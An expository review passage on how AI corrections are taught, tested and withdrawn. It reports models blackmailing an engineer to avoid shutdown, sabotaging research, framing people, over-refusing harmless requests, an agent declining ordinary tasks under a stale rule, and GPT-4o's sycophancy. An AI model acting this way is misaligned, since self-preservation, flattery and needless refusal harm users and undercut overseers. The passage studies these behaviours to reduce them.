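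A phrase such as "forest" tells the classifier what to ignore, which is only part of a reason. The classifier still has to learn what matters from the existing labels. Two years earlier, *Fixing Model Bugs with Natural Language Patches* (Murty, Manning and colleagues, 2022) gave text classifiers fuller statements, such as that a review with two stars is negative. One to seven statements raised accuracy by one to four points on parts of a test set of reviews, and it could take as many as 100 labelled examples to match the effect of a small set of statements.

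Lee and colleagues hoped to extend their approach to large language models, where users have a harder time getting an overview of the errors. AI companies have since run the largest tests of explanations in language models, using failures the companies chose and training data written by models.

### Reasons for good conduct

In 2025, Anthropic reported that AI models from several companies sometimes behaved badly in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer who was about to shut them down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) describes how the company tried to correct this behavior in its own models.

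Kutasov and colleagues first looked for the cause. Most of the safety training for the Claude 4 models had consisted of ordinary conversations without tool use. The researchers concluded that this left a gap, so a model working as an agent fell back on what it had learned from general text, including science fiction about dangerous AI.

The main test averaged results from three scenarios in which the model could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of attempts. The team tried the obvious correction, which was to train the model on examples of good conduct in similar situations. They had Claude write scenarios in which an assistant could reach its goal by unethical means, such as sabotaging a rival AI, and kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant didn't do so. Training on these reduced the rate only to 15%.

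Next, they gave the model extra instructions while it wrote the responses, for example to acknowledge uncertainty and to work openly within established rules. They removed these instructions before training. As before, they kept only responses in which the assistant behaved well, but more of these now discussed the ethics of the situation. This brought the rate down to about 3%.

| Training data | Tokens | Misconduct |
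|---|---|---|
| No additional data | None | 22% |
| Test-like scenarios, good conduct | About 30 million | 15% |
| Test-like scenarios, good conduct and ethical reasoning | About 30 million | About 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | About 85 million | About 1% |
| Conversations that give advice | 3 million | About 1% |

The difference between 15% and 3% isn't due to the amount of data, because the team got similar results when it repeated some of the comparisons with exactly 8,000 transcripts in each set. But the responses probably differed in more than their reasons. In the published samples, the response with more ethical reasoning also included a plan to document the problem and raise it through the proper channels, so the model may have learned partly from this better conduct.

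### Advice about somebody else's dilemma

The last row of the table comes from very different data, in which a user faces the dilemma and asks Claude only for advice. In one conversation, a security engineer at a power company asks how far to let automatic defences act without human approval. Claude declines to name a threshold, explains why that decision belongs to the company's people, and suggests other ways to speed up approvals.

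Anthropic has written a constitution for Claude, a long document about how the model should think and behave and why. Claude used it to write the conversations in six steps:

1. Divide the constitution into sections.
2. Invent a difficult situation in which a user needs help.
3. Draft the user's message.
4. Review the message and improve it.
5. Answer it, with an instruction to follow the constitution.
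6. Reread the whole conversation next to the relevant section, and rewrite the answer to fit it as closely as possible.

Misconduct rose only to 2% when the team skipped step 4, which is within the margin of error, but it rose to 19% when they skipped step 6, just below the untrained model's 22%. The unusual format and varied topics therefore did very little without the final rewriting. Asking for a principled answer was not enough either, since the drafts from step 5 already followed such an instruction.

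This result supports the idea that the content of the explanation matters, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the reasons, because a rewritten answer may also be clearer, more careful or more consistent with the others. A cleaner test would compare two sets of answers that give the same advice and match in length and quality, one with the right reasons and the other with irrelevant ones.

*Teaching Claude Why* also reports gains from variety alone. In one experiment, the team added longer background instructions and descriptions of tools the model never needed to simple training conversations. The model then improved somewhat faster on the misconduct tests, although the additions included no explanations.

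### How training on the test hides a problem

The advice conversations have another advantage, which the misconduct rate alone doesn't show. A test covers only a small sample of the situations in which a failure can occur. Suppose a model misbehaves in 100 kinds of situation and the test covers five. If developers train on close copies of those five, the measured rate can fall to zero while the other 95 remain, and they have lost the instrument that was detecting the problem. (Training can also teach a model to conceal a fault, which is a different danger.)

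Something like this seems to have happened with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained on the test-like scenarios. Its blackmail rate was near zero, but in situations unlike its training data it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, a later model. The two models differ in many other ways, so this comparison is only suggestive. The experimental models provide better evidence, because the one trained on 3 million tokens of advice had the best overall score for misconduct on a broader automated audit, ahead of those trained on 30 million and 85 million tokens of test-like scenarios.

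If a team corrects its agent on ten checkout tasks and then tests it on ten more checkout tasks, the team can't tell whether the corrections would help with other kinds of tasks or only fixed checkout.

Kutasov and colleagues don't think every correction needs an explanation. For a narrow fault, such as a weakness to one jailbreak (a prompt that gets a model to ignore its safety training), they consider it sensible to train directly on the failing cases. They chose the broader approach because they saw blackmail as one symptom of a wider problem, which this report calls a representative failure. However, whether a fault is narrow depends on its cause, which is often unclear when somebody makes the correction.

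### The same examples, two different values

If reasons work by settling what an example means, the same examples should teach different things to models that have learned different reasons. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) tested this directly. A model spec is a developer's description of how a model should behave. Midtraining here means a stage between the first training on general text and the later training on examples of good behaviour, in which the model trains on many invented documents that discuss the spec. The aim is to change $P(A)/P(B)$ in the formula above before training on the examples begins.

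The examples were conversations in which an assistant stated preferences about cheese, such as liking cream cheese better than Brie. These preferences could come from a taste for cheap, widely available things or for American ones. Li and colleagues wrote a spec for each explanation and trained two copies of a small open model, Llama 3.1-8B, each on documents about a different spec. They then trained both copies on the same cheese conversations. The copy trained on the affordability spec came to favour affordable options in art, transport and fashion, while the copy trained on the pro-American spec took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions.

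They also applied the method to misconduct by AI agents, using a spec that explained, among other things, why a fear of being replaced can distort judgement. They trained the models on the documents first, then on simple conversations that showed the behaviour the spec called for. This reduced the misconduct rate in two open models, from 68% to 5% in Qwen2.5-32B and from 54% to 7% in Qwen3-32B. Training on conversations that included written reasoning, without the documents, reduced the rates to 48% and 14%. With enough of those conversations, Qwen3-32B did about as well without the documents as with them, so the explanation seems to help most when examples are scarce, as they usually are with human corrections.

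Li and colleagues tested whether reasons help more than added detail. They expanded five rules with either explanations or more detailed subrules, keeping the two versions equally long and the amount of training data the same. Both versions reduced misconduct compared with the bare rules, but they differed in how often the model reinterpreted its own safety rules to justify doing harm. In Qwen2.5-32B, this occurred in 20% of cases with the bare rules, 12% with subrules and 2% with explanations. In Qwen3-32B, the figures were 6%, 2% and 0%. This is better evidence for giving reasons than the Claude experiments provide, because length and the amount of data stayed the same. It also shows that people who can't explain a rule can still improve it by adding more detailed subrules.

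### Attempts to repeat the result

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, repeated the cheese experiment as closely as they could on six models. They point out that the documents may simply teach the value themselves, without affecting what the cheese examples mean to the model. To separate the two effects, they calculated

$$T(+,+) - T(-,+) - T(+,-) + T(-,-),$$

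where $T$ measures how strongly the model expresses the value. The first sign shows whether it read the documents, and the second whether it saw the cheese conversations. If documents alone raise $T$ by 0.2, and raise it by 0.2 when the cheese conversations follow as well, the result is zero and the documents have not changed what the examples teach. A positive result means that the two work better together than their separate effects would suggest.

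Baines and colleagues tested six models on two values, which gave 12 results. Six were clearly positive, one was marginal and five were indistinguishable from zero. Llama showed the effect for pro-American values but not for affordability, and Nemo showed the reverse. Each model was trained only once per condition, and some of the materials had to be reconstructed. Even with these limitations, the evidence that a reason determines what an example teaches is now a small and inconsistent effect.

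They also tested what happens when a few examples contradict the explanation. In an invented world, an AI dispatcher assigns crews to trading ships. The model first trained on a group of documents describing a charter that favours, for instance, crews with fewer runs that year. It then trained on 8,192 assignments in which the charter's choice was also the cheapest. When the charter's choice was later not the cheapest, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. Replacing 164 of the examples, or 2%, with ones that put profit first reduced this to 13%. In conversation, the model still described and endorsed the charter about as often as before.

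The explanation offered more protection in a repeat of the misconduct experiment. The same proportion of contradictory examples raised Qwen2.5-32B's misconduct rate from 6% to 31% if it had read the documents, and from 44% to 65% if it hadn't. In real use, 2% of users' corrections could easily contradict the others, since people change their minds and disagree about what a good result looks like.

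Explanations also helped only partly with rules that no example had shown. In one experiment, the training examples demonstrated five of the charter's seven rules. Documents about all seven raised compliance with the other two from 19% to 53% in the largest model and from 26% to 37% in a smaller one. The gain shrank when the documents described those two rules without showing anyone apply them.

Explanations without examples of the behaviour have done worse still. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) describes a model trained on 230,000 documents in which AI systems faced a choice, behaved well and had reasons for it. After further training in mathematics, coding and reasoning, the model did about as well on most conversation and agent tests as one trained on documents about AI systems behaving badly. In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh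 (2026) used documents to teach a model compassion for animals, but the model's advantage disappeared after training on 5,000 examples of unrelated instruction-following.

A Google DeepMind team trained Gemini 3 Flash on documents and example conversations. The conversations improved results on all four safety tests, and the documents improved results on most of them. *synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* (2026) reports that early versions of the model could list the intended traits but didn't reliably show them in conversation, which resembles the access–compliance gap in coding agents.

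### One user, one sentence

People wrote the constitution, the specs and the lists of traits behind all of these explanations, and models then turned them into thousands of documents or conversations. None of the companies reports how many hours the human work took. A user who adds "because nobody will need them again" to a correction supplies much less than a constitution, and no company is likely to generate millions of tokens from it. In a rule store, the sentence would just be included in the prompt.

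*RLVF* (Stephan, Khazatsky and colleagues, 2024) comes closer to the user's situation. The researchers tried to train a small open model, Mistral-7B, to follow each of 100 short pieces of feedback, such as "Don't use emojis when drafting emails to my boss", only where it applied. Their method, C3PO, has GPT-4 turn the feedback into practice requests. Some call for the new behaviour, and others are near misses, such as a question about C++ libraries when the user wants only Python questions answered with code alone. Where the feedback applies, the model revises its answers and learns to prefer the revisions. It also trains on its original answers to near misses and unrelated requests, so that its behaviour there stays the same.

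The next table shows how much each approach changed the model's answers. In the first column, 1 would mean that every answer followed the feedback much better than before. In the second, 0 would mean that answers didn't change where the feedback didn't apply.

| Approach | Where the feedback applies | Where it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback in the prompt | 0.68 | 0.50 |
| The same, but the model first considers whether it applies | 0.40 | 0.25 |
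| Training only on cases where it applies | 0.33 | 0.52 |
| C3PO, with near misses | 0.56 | 0.15 |

When the feedback was in its prompt, the model followed it well but also often applied it where it shouldn't have, even though the user had stated the scope. Newer models are probably better at this. But Google DeepMind ran into a similar problem in 2026 when it trained Gemini to ask for clarification of vague requests. Every example was reasonable, but nearly all ended in a question, and the model began asking for clarification of "What is 1+1?"

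The feedback that Stephan and colleagues quote includes a scope but no reason, so their experiment can't show whether a reason would have limited the overreach. None of the company experiments compared a user's correction with and without its explanation. But they make it plausible that an explanation would help, particularly if a capable model uses it to write varied examples and checks each one against the stated purpose. A developer's reason could be the starting point for this process, as a section of Anthropic's constitution is, but on a much smaller scale. Someone would still have to check that the model had understood the reason.

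Adding a reason takes only a few seconds, so it is probably worth doing even on this evidence. Researchers could test the effect directly with a fairly simple experiment: collect 50 real corrections, ask the users for their reasons, and give an agent each correction with and without the reason. The held-out tasks would need to include near misses, such as the conversion script and the half-finished export.

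## What can a correction break, and when should it be withdrawn?

Near misses can reveal regressions, which are cases the system handled well before a correction and handles badly after it. A rule about temporary files has caused a regression if the agent now deletes the developer's half-finished export, which it used to leave alone. Users probably miss many regressions, because after a correction they check for the old mistake and have no reason to recheck what used to work.

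### How one fix causes another fault

In a model's weights, regressions arise because the same numbers serve many tasks. Let $g_A$ be the gradient of the error on the corrected task, which is the direction of change in the weights that raises this error fastest, and let $g_B$ be the gradient for some other task. Training on the correction moves the weights a small step of size $\eta$ against $g_A$. This changes the error on the other task by about

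$$-\eta\, g_A \cdot g_B.$$

The correction can also change the error on the other task. That error falls if the two gradients point in similar directions (transfer) and rises if they point in opposing directions (regression).

Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives an example from the training of Beam, its open-weight language model. Some training tasks required Beam to ask a simulated user for missing details, and it then began to ask needless follow-up questions in other conversations. Reflection added two automatic graders to the reward for helpful conversation. One penalised unnecessary content, including follow-up questions, and the other penalised withholding content, for example by asking for clarification instead of answering. The penalties reduced the needless questions, though the company doesn't report by how much. Cursor and Google DeepMind had similar trouble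 with clarifying questions, perhaps because a model can answer almost any request with a question.

A written rule doesn't change the model's weights, but an agent can apply it in situations its author didn't intend, so *TellOnce* keeps rules with an unclear scope inactive. *Lessons Outlive Their Failures* (Hassanzadeh Aliabadi, 2026) describes a rule that required agents to stop and ask before doing non-essential technical work when a deadline was close. In a later experiment, an agent worked on an old copy of the project while the computer's clock showed the current date, so old deadlines looked imminent. The agent declined one small job in all six attempts. Executable checks can also apply too broadly. In the same project, a guard against destructive commands blocked a harmless edit because the edit's description quoted such a command.

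Rules can also contradict each other, for example "delete your temporary files" and "never delete anything without asking". A file with 40 rules has 780 pairs that could conflict, and few people will check a new rule against all the old ones. The contradictory instruction in McMillan's study did no detectable harm, but it concerned a single simple rule.

The evidence on crowded prompts is mixed. *Why Does CLAUDE.md Keep Growing?* (Chakrabarti, 2026) cites benchmarks in which models follow instructions less well as requirements are added. But in McMillan's study and in *TellOnce*, extra text in the rules had no detectable effect. Requirements probably interfere with each other more when they all apply to one answer than when most are irrelevant to the task.

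### Damage close to the repair

Developers can also change a model's behaviour without changing its weights. A method called steering adds a chosen pattern to the model's activations, the numbers it computes while producing an answer. *PatchBench* (Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues, 2026) tested four steering methods as repairs for one kind of failure, in which an open model had helped with a harmful request instead of refusing it.

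They used 50 such failures for each of four models. For each failure, they generated 19 variants of the harmful request and 10 harmless requests that resembled it, either in structure or in wording. A precise repair would make the model refuse the first group and keep answering the second. They also ran MMLU, a common test of general knowledge. Five of the 16 combinations show how differently the repairs behaved:

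| Method and model | Harmful requests refused | Harmless lookalikes answered | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAST, Llama 8B | 31.2% → 81.5% | 97.1% → 70.8% | 68.3% → 68.2% |
| CAST, Gemma 4B | 18.2% → 58.5% | 98.8% → 76.8% | 58.4% → 57.9% |
| AST, Gemma 4B | 18.2% → 87.1% | 98.8% → 28.4% | 58.4% → 41.2% |
| AlphaSteer, Qwen 3B | 40.1% → 92.5% | 98.6% → 94.2% | 66.5% → 61.6% |
| AlphaSteer, Mistral 7B | 32.2% → 73.2% | 99.2% → 95.8% | 62.0% → 51.7% |

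AST pushes the model towards refusal on every request, and it made Gemma refuse most harmless ones. CAST pushes only when the activations match a certain pattern. It barely changed Llama's general knowledge score, but Llama refused more than a quarter of the harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. A team that tested only general knowledge would have missed this. On Mistral, AlphaSteer did little damage on requests similar to those it was meant to fix, but the general knowledge score fell by ten points. A team therefore needs to test both general knowledge and harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.

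Canesse and colleagues used an automatic classifier to detect refusals. It agreed with human reviewers on 92.6% of a sample and missed refusals more often than it flagged false ones, so the repairs may have caused slightly more refusals of harmless requests than the study measured. These repairs all push a model towards refusal, and milder corrections may do less harm.

### Five repairs in a row

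Users find failures one at a time, so a later repair could undo an earlier one. In *RESCUE*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested this with two open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. For each model, they chose five recurring errors on school maths problems, such as averaging scores incorrectly after dropping the lowest, and generated 100 variants of each problem.

Their method looks for a small set of rows in the model's weight matrices that it can switch off to remove the error without spoiling correct answers. If a step in this search would improve the faulty answers but worsen the correct ones, the method removes the conflicting part of the step. Training then changes only these rows, which made up less than 1% of the candidate rows when the team repaired each error separately.

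Five repairs in sequence raised average accuracy on the five problem sets from 1.8% to 90.8% for Qwen and from 19.6% to 92.6% for Llama. No repair lost more than eight percentage points of accuracy after later repairs.

This is less reassuring than it looks, because Liu and colleagues measured retention on the same problem sets they had used for the repairs. The final Qwen model scored 80% on GSM8K, the public maths test from which the errors came, exactly as it had before the first repair. Llama gained three points on that test but lost six on a harder maths test and two on the average of eight other tests. (The comparison is rough, since the accuracies on the problem sets come from models with the faulty rows switched off and the public scores from models with those rows retrained.)

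The repairs were probably close to patches, and they may have interfered little because each one changed little. A test with reworded problems supports this. Switching off the rows found for the original wording raised Qwen's accuracy by an average of 15 points on the reworded versions, compared with 74 to 91 points on the originals.

The sequential test had no comparison with ordinary fine-tuning. In a separate test on a mixture of errors, the effect of a common fine-tuning method depended on the model. It lowered Llama's GSM8K score from 73% to 50%, while the restricted method raised it to 77%. On Qwen, the common method raised the score from 80% to 88% and did no harm on average elsewhere.

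### Why rule files keep growing

Written rules are easy to delete, but people seldom delete them. Chakrabarti tracked 247,694 instructions through the histories of 1,867 public code repositories. On average, a rule file more than tripled in length over its lifetime, and the median file ended with 39 instructions. About two thirds of the deleted instructions disappeared in rewrites that removed at least three quarters of a file. In 52 files with enough history before and after a rewrite, growth was faster after the rewrite than before it. Many of the new rules are probably corrections. In a survey of 99 practitioners that Hassanzadeh Aliabadi cites, 78% said they had changed rules to correct AI errors, most often by adding a prohibition.

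Outside mass rewrites, older instructions were less likely to disappear than newer ones. Chakrabarti's explanation is that people forget why a rule is there and then don't dare to remove it. The model behind this gives an instruction of age $a$, counted in saved changes to the project, a chance of deletion

$$h(a) = e^{-ba}\, s(a),$$

where $e^{-ba}$ is the probability that the maintainer can still recover the reason and $s(a)$ is the probability that the instruction is in fact unnecessary. In the data, the first factor halves about every three changes.

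Suppose a team adds five instructions with every change. If each instruction always had a 6% chance of being deleted at each change, the file would settle at about 80 instructions. If the chance started at 6% but halved every three changes, about three quarters of instructions would never be deleted, and the file would keep growing by nearly four instructions per change. The evidence for this decline is correlational, and surviving instructions might be the better ones. Chakrabarti tested a version of that explanation and found it fitted the data worse.

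Testing can't fully replace the lost reason, because rules overlap. If two rules both keep the agent away from the developer's export, removing either one alone changes nothing, and a team might conclude that it needs neither. To check a file of 39 rules for every such overlap, the team would have to test $2^{39}$ versions, or about 550 billion.

Chakrabarti also ran a simulation in which a model maintained a prompt for 51 rounds, learning about hidden requirements only through failures. Without comments, the prompt grew to about three times the size of a reference set of instructions. When the maintaining model could attach a comment explaining which failure had led to each instruction, the prompt ended 1.4% above the reference size. The model doing the tasks never saw the comments. Both prompts satisfied 44% of the requirements, while the reference instructions satisfied about 86%, so the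 comments kept the prompt short without making it more effective. In a related experiment, comments taken from unrelated tasks shortened the prompt just as much but lowered the share of satisfied requirements by five points, so the maintainer needs comments that give the right reasons.

A small test on 11 real rule files compared ways of pruning them. The original files averaged 111 instructions, and agents complied in 42.1% of the cases tested. Compliance fell to 37.5% after the projects' own mass rewrites, which left an average of 27 instructions. When a model pruned the files to 92 instructions, using reasons reconstructed from each project's history, compliance was 44.2%. That gain over the original files is modest, but the results suggest that careless deletion does more harm than leaving a file long. Only 0.9% of the instructions in the public repositories included a reason.

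It isn't clear whether these files help agents finish their work. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (2026) found that they don't significantly improve performance on coding tasks, although agents follow them and therefore test and explore more. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi reports that the files also raised token costs by more than 20%. Chakrabarti cites another study in which agents ran faster and wrote less when a project had such a file. Neither result shows whether a particular rule is worth keeping, since a rule about leftover files can work without helping the agent fix more bugs.

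### Six weeks of corrections in one project

Hassanzadeh Aliabadi tracked individual fixes in a personal project that holds notes and small programs for job applications, language study and administration. Three agent tools edited it daily under shared rules. The study covers six weeks in September and October 2026 and records 118 failures, nearly all from that period. A written policy required a fix and a reason for every mistake that might recur.

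Of the 118 fixes, 39 were followed by another failure of the same kind, and eight by at least a week without one. The outcome of the other 71 is unknown, mostly because the fix came less than a week before the study ended. The failure rate can't be read as 39 out of 47, because a recurrence counted immediately while a success needed a week to count. Also, 57 of the 118 fixes only repaired the affected document and added no rule or check that could have prevented a repeat.

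The largest group, with 48 failures, was documentation that no longer matched the project. Two audits on the same day uncovered 35 of them. The problem is known to have come back in 13 of the 48 cases, and is not known to have stayed away in any. Each check added in response stopped the pattern it covered but no others. After Hassanzadeh Aliabadi added a check for files that have to change together, outdated counts appeared elsewhere. After a check for the counts was added, references to old program names turned up.

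Some fixes caused new failures. A timer that kept copies of the project in sync also ran while agents were working and sometimes created conflicts between files. The main rule file nearly quadrupled in two weeks, from 916 to 3,543 words. A size limit shrank that file, but much of the text moved to other rule files, and the total length of the rules kept rising. A manual clean-up then cut the total by 32%, but it grew by 27% over the next three weeks.

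Hassanzadeh Aliabadi tested whether old fixes were still necessary by recreating the project as it stood just before each of five fixes. An agent running on Claude Sonnet 5.5 then attempted the original task three times without the fix and three times with it.

| Past failure | Fix | Failures without the fix | Failures with the fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outdated counts left in the documentation | Executable check | 3 of 3 | 0 of 2 |
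| Quoting a decision that a later note had reversed | Written rule | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| A forbidden dash in a cover letter | Executable check | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| A command that wiped unsaved notes | Guard that blocks the command | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Time estimates at least twice too long | Written rule | Agent declined the task | Agent declined the task |

The agent completed four of the five tasks, and in three of those four the failure didn't occur even without the fix. One run with the check for counts is missing because the agent declined it. Only the case of the reversed decision tests whether a rule has become unnecessary. The cover letter task still included a written ban on the dash in both versions. On the fourth task, the agent never tried the dangerous command, so the guard had nothing to block.

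Three runs are very weak evidence. An agent that fails each run with probability $p$ passes $n$ independent runs in a row with probability $(1-p)^n$, so one that fails half the time passes three in a row one time in eight. At 95% confidence, three clean runs rule out only failure rates above about 63%, and ruling out rates above 10% takes 29 clean runs. Even the clearest result in the table, three failures out of three against none out of two, would arise by chance one time in ten if the check made no difference.

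The study also can't show that better models made the fixes obsolete. The original failures came from other models and tools, and a reconstructed task may lack whatever triggered the mistake. Tests on older models give only hints. Without the check, Sonnet 4.5 wrote the forbidden dash in one of three letters. It gave two bad time estimates in three runs both with and without the rule about them. One person designed the project, wrote most of the fixes and judged the results, so other projects could look quite different. Replays are cheap, though, as all 30 runs took ten minutes and cost about $3.55.

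### Taking back one person's corrections

Withdrawing a correction is harder when other people have made corrections since. Pathak and Krishna (2026), in *Who Taught the Robot That?*, simulated robots that several users corrected in turn, with further training after each session. They then tried to remove one user's influence, aiming for the robot that would have existed if that user had never taken part. They could compute this target because the users were programs, so they could rerun the whole history without that user.

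The result depended on how people gave corrections. When users took full control, a log of the training updates was enough. Repeating the remaining sessions in their original order produced a robot as close to the goal as random variation in training allows. Deleting the user's data and retraining on everything else at once worked less well, because it lost the order in which the robot had learned.

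When users only nudged the robot, none of the methods worked. The log then records a mixture of two actions,

$$a = (1-\alpha)\,a^{\text{robot}} + \alpha\, a^{\text{exp}},$$

where $a^{\text{exp}}$ is what the user wanted and $\alpha$ is the strength of the nudge. Suppose −1 means steering towards the lower of two gaps in a wall and +1 towards the upper one. Anna has taught the robot to use the lower gap. Ben wants the upper one and nudges with a strength of 0.3, so the log records $0.7 \times (-1) + 0.3 \times 1 = -0.4$. Ben's own correction still points towards Anna's gap. If Anna had never been there and the robot had headed for the middle, the same nudge would have been recorded as +0.3.

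Even replacing the recorded actions with what each user really wanted didn't bring the robot's overall behaviour much closer to the goal. The removed user had also changed which situations the other users saw and corrected, and no log contains the corrections they would have made without that user.

An operator could also ignore the unwanted user and let the others keep training the robot. In one test, all the remaining users opposed a habit that a harmful user had taught. At first, the robot showed the habit on 66 percentage points more trips than a robot that had never received that user's corrections. After eight more rounds, the gap was 10 points. The habit persisted because the old corrections were still in the stored training data. When those were deleted, the gap fell to one point.

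Pathak and Krishna used small networks and perfectly consistent users, and the effects were not much larger than the variation between training runs. Even so, an edited file resembles a nudge, because the lines a developer leaves alone still reflect the rules the agent was following. A company that retrains every few hours would have to repeat every later cycle to remove one user's influence exactly. Written rules are easier to withdraw, unless later rules depend on them. For example, "Treat log files the same way" becomes meaningless if someone deletes the earlier rule about temporary files.

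### A procedure for adding and retiring rules

Before activating a rule, a team can run a regression set, a fixed collection of tasks the agent already handles well. The set for the temporary-files rule should include the near misses and ordinary tasks unrelated to files. Running 20 tasks three times each, with and without the rule, would cost about $14 at the price of Hassanzadeh Aliabadi's runs.

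The team should also store the reason for the rule, the model that made the mistake, and a copy of the project from just before the mistake. After each model upgrade, the agent repeats the original task without the rule. At the same price, 29 runs cost about $3.40. If the failure doesn't come back, the rule is a candidate for removal. Since rules can overlap, the team should then rerun the regression set with all the candidates removed together.

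Some rules should stay even after a replay shows no violations. An agent that didn't try to delete the export in 29 runs may still try in the next thousand, and a rule that rarely blocks anything does little harm compared with losing the work. Chakrabarti recommends that a person approve deletions and that automatic pruning leave safety rules alone.

An expiry date covers changes unrelated to the model, such as a new folder layout or a colleague who wants to keep the scripts. When the date arrives, the team should test the rule again instead of deleting it automatically. Nobody seems to have tried these steps together over a long period, and someone still has to decide whether the original correction was right.

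## What if the human signal is wrong, gamed or blind?

A correction may be wrong even if the team stores it carefully, tests it for regressions and reviews it on schedule. The user may have misjudged the case, preferred a flattering answer or deliberately submitted false information. Many failures also never produce a correction because nobody notices them.

### Is ordinary feedback too noisy to learn from?

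Jin and colleagues improved a model with feedback from WildChat conversations, but most of the gain disappeared when they removed their quality filter. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, got mixed results from WildChat and from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of conversations from a website where people compare chatbots. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini to find messages in which users were dissatisfied with an answer, then to write a new answer either from the original request alone or from the request, the old answer and the user's complaint.

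The researchers fine-tuned two small open models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, on 20,000 conversations with each kind of answer. If the complaints contained useful information, the second kind should have produced better models. GPT-4 graded the resulting models on MT-Bench, a set of 80 short questions, and on 500 longer and more complex requests from WildBench.

| Model and source of conversations | MT-Bench, without complaints | MT-Bench, with complaints | WildBench, without complaints | WildBench, with complaints |
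|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna, LMSYS | 6.53 | 6.68 | 28.7 | 24.5 |
| Vicuna, WildChat | 6.38 | 6.86 | 28.0 | 23.4 |
| Mistral, LMSYS | 5.87 | 5.86 | 49.0 | 41.5 |
| Mistral, WildChat | 5.77 | 6.32 | 51.7 | 31.8 |

Using the complaints helped on the short questions in three of four cases and hurt on the long ones in all four. Training on answers based on complaints left Vicuna's WildBench score below the 26.0 it had before any training.

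Liu and colleagues suggest that WildBench requests already state what the user wants, and that training a model to guess unstated preferences may make it follow such requests less closely. For example, a user might ask for a pasta recipe and then say that it should be vegan. The correction is right for that user, but training on the revised answer teaches the model to give a vegan recipe to anyone who asks for pasta.

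Some of the noise also came from the software used to detect feedback. In conversations that people had labelled in full, the detection prompt found only 36% of the feedback, and 39% of the messages it flagged contained none.

### A defence of the feedback

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, argue that the trouble lies mostly in how researchers measure the benefit. They took 500 hard requests, many of them about programming and mathematics, with answers from OpenAI's o3. Gemini 3 Flash then made four faulty copies of each answer by reversing cause and effect, dropping an essential detail, swapping a name or inverting a condition. In one example, a command to delete inactive accounts became a command to delete every account. Two models then tried to improve the faulty answers, with different amounts of help:

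| What the feedback contained | Faults fixed by Gemini 3 Flash | Faults fixed by Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 86.3% | 49.2% |
| Something is wrong | 89.7% | 59.5% |
| What is wrong | 92.8% | 65.9% |
| How to fix it | 95.6% | 80.8% |

The two middle rows come from a smaller sample. Even a bare statement that something was wrong helped, and more specific feedback helped more, especially for the weaker model. With 1,000 pieces of feedback from real conversations, the share of faults fixed rose from 70% to 89% for Gemini and from 26% to 53% for Qwen.

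A stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, then compared the revisions made with and without feedback, but did not see the feedback. Don-Yehiya and colleagues looked at the cases where only the revision with feedback had fixed the fault. With planted errors, the judge preferred that revision in 55% of Gemini's cases and 81% of Qwen's. With real feedback, it did so in only 34% of Gemini's and 54% of Qwen's. Ties counted as mistakes. Yet when two answers differed only in the planted error, the judge chose the correct one at least 96% of the time. It seems to miss the error more often when the answers also differ in style and layout.

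This is good evidence that complaints contain information a model lacks, and that asking a judge which answer is better overall is a poor way to test a correction. It doesn't refute the WildBench losses, because Don-Yehiya and colleagues only revised answers and trained no model. They also excluded feedback that applied to only one user, such as the request for a vegan recipe, which was about half of what they had collected. Liu and colleagues had no such filter. So both findings may be right. Feedback could reliably improve the answer it refers to and still do harm when training applies it to everyone.

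Neither study shows how often users are right. For the real conversations, Don-Yehiya and colleagues counted a fault as fixed if the revision did what the feedback asked, so obeying a mistaken complaint would count as a success. On those conversations, the automatic grader's verdicts also agreed only weakly with human annotators' verdicts, though the two agreed well on the planted errors. When Google DeepMind researchers gave Gemini 3.1 Pro plausible but wrong advice, its pass rate on a test of command-line work fell from 67.4% to 36.0%, according to EconoTimes' *Misleading Advice Drives 46.7% Relative Decline in Gemini 3.1 Pro Test Score* (2026). Warning the model to watch for bad suggestions recovered only part of the loss.

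A team can reduce the noise by sorting feedback by whom it applies to before training on it, and testing after training whether the specific fault is gone. Asking several people also helps. If three people are each right 80% of the time and make their mistakes independently, the majority is right about 90% of the time. But a majority vote doesn't help when most people make the same mistake.

### When users reward flattery

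On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it told people what they wanted to hear. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI considers this signal generally useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But users sometimes favour agreeable answers, and the company thinks this probably amplified the problem. The update also changed how the model used memory and added fresher data, among other things, and each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main reward signal,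 which had been limiting sycophancy.

An invented example shows how changes that are harmless separately can do this. A user describes a risky business plan, and the model can answer candidly or flatter them. The main reward gives the candid answer 0.9 and the flattering one 0.6, while a reward based on users' reactions gives them 0.6 and 0.95. If reactions make up a quarter of the total, the candid answer wins by 0.83 to 0.69. If the team adds a second signal with the same bias and weight, the flattering answer wins by 0.78 to 0.75, a problem the team would not have found by testing either signal alone.

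OpenAI tested the combined update before release. Its standard evaluations looked good, but none of those required for release measured sycophancy. In an A/B test, the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. This was weak evidence, because the test relied on much the same kind of user reaction as the new reward and so had the same bias. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway because the users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision.

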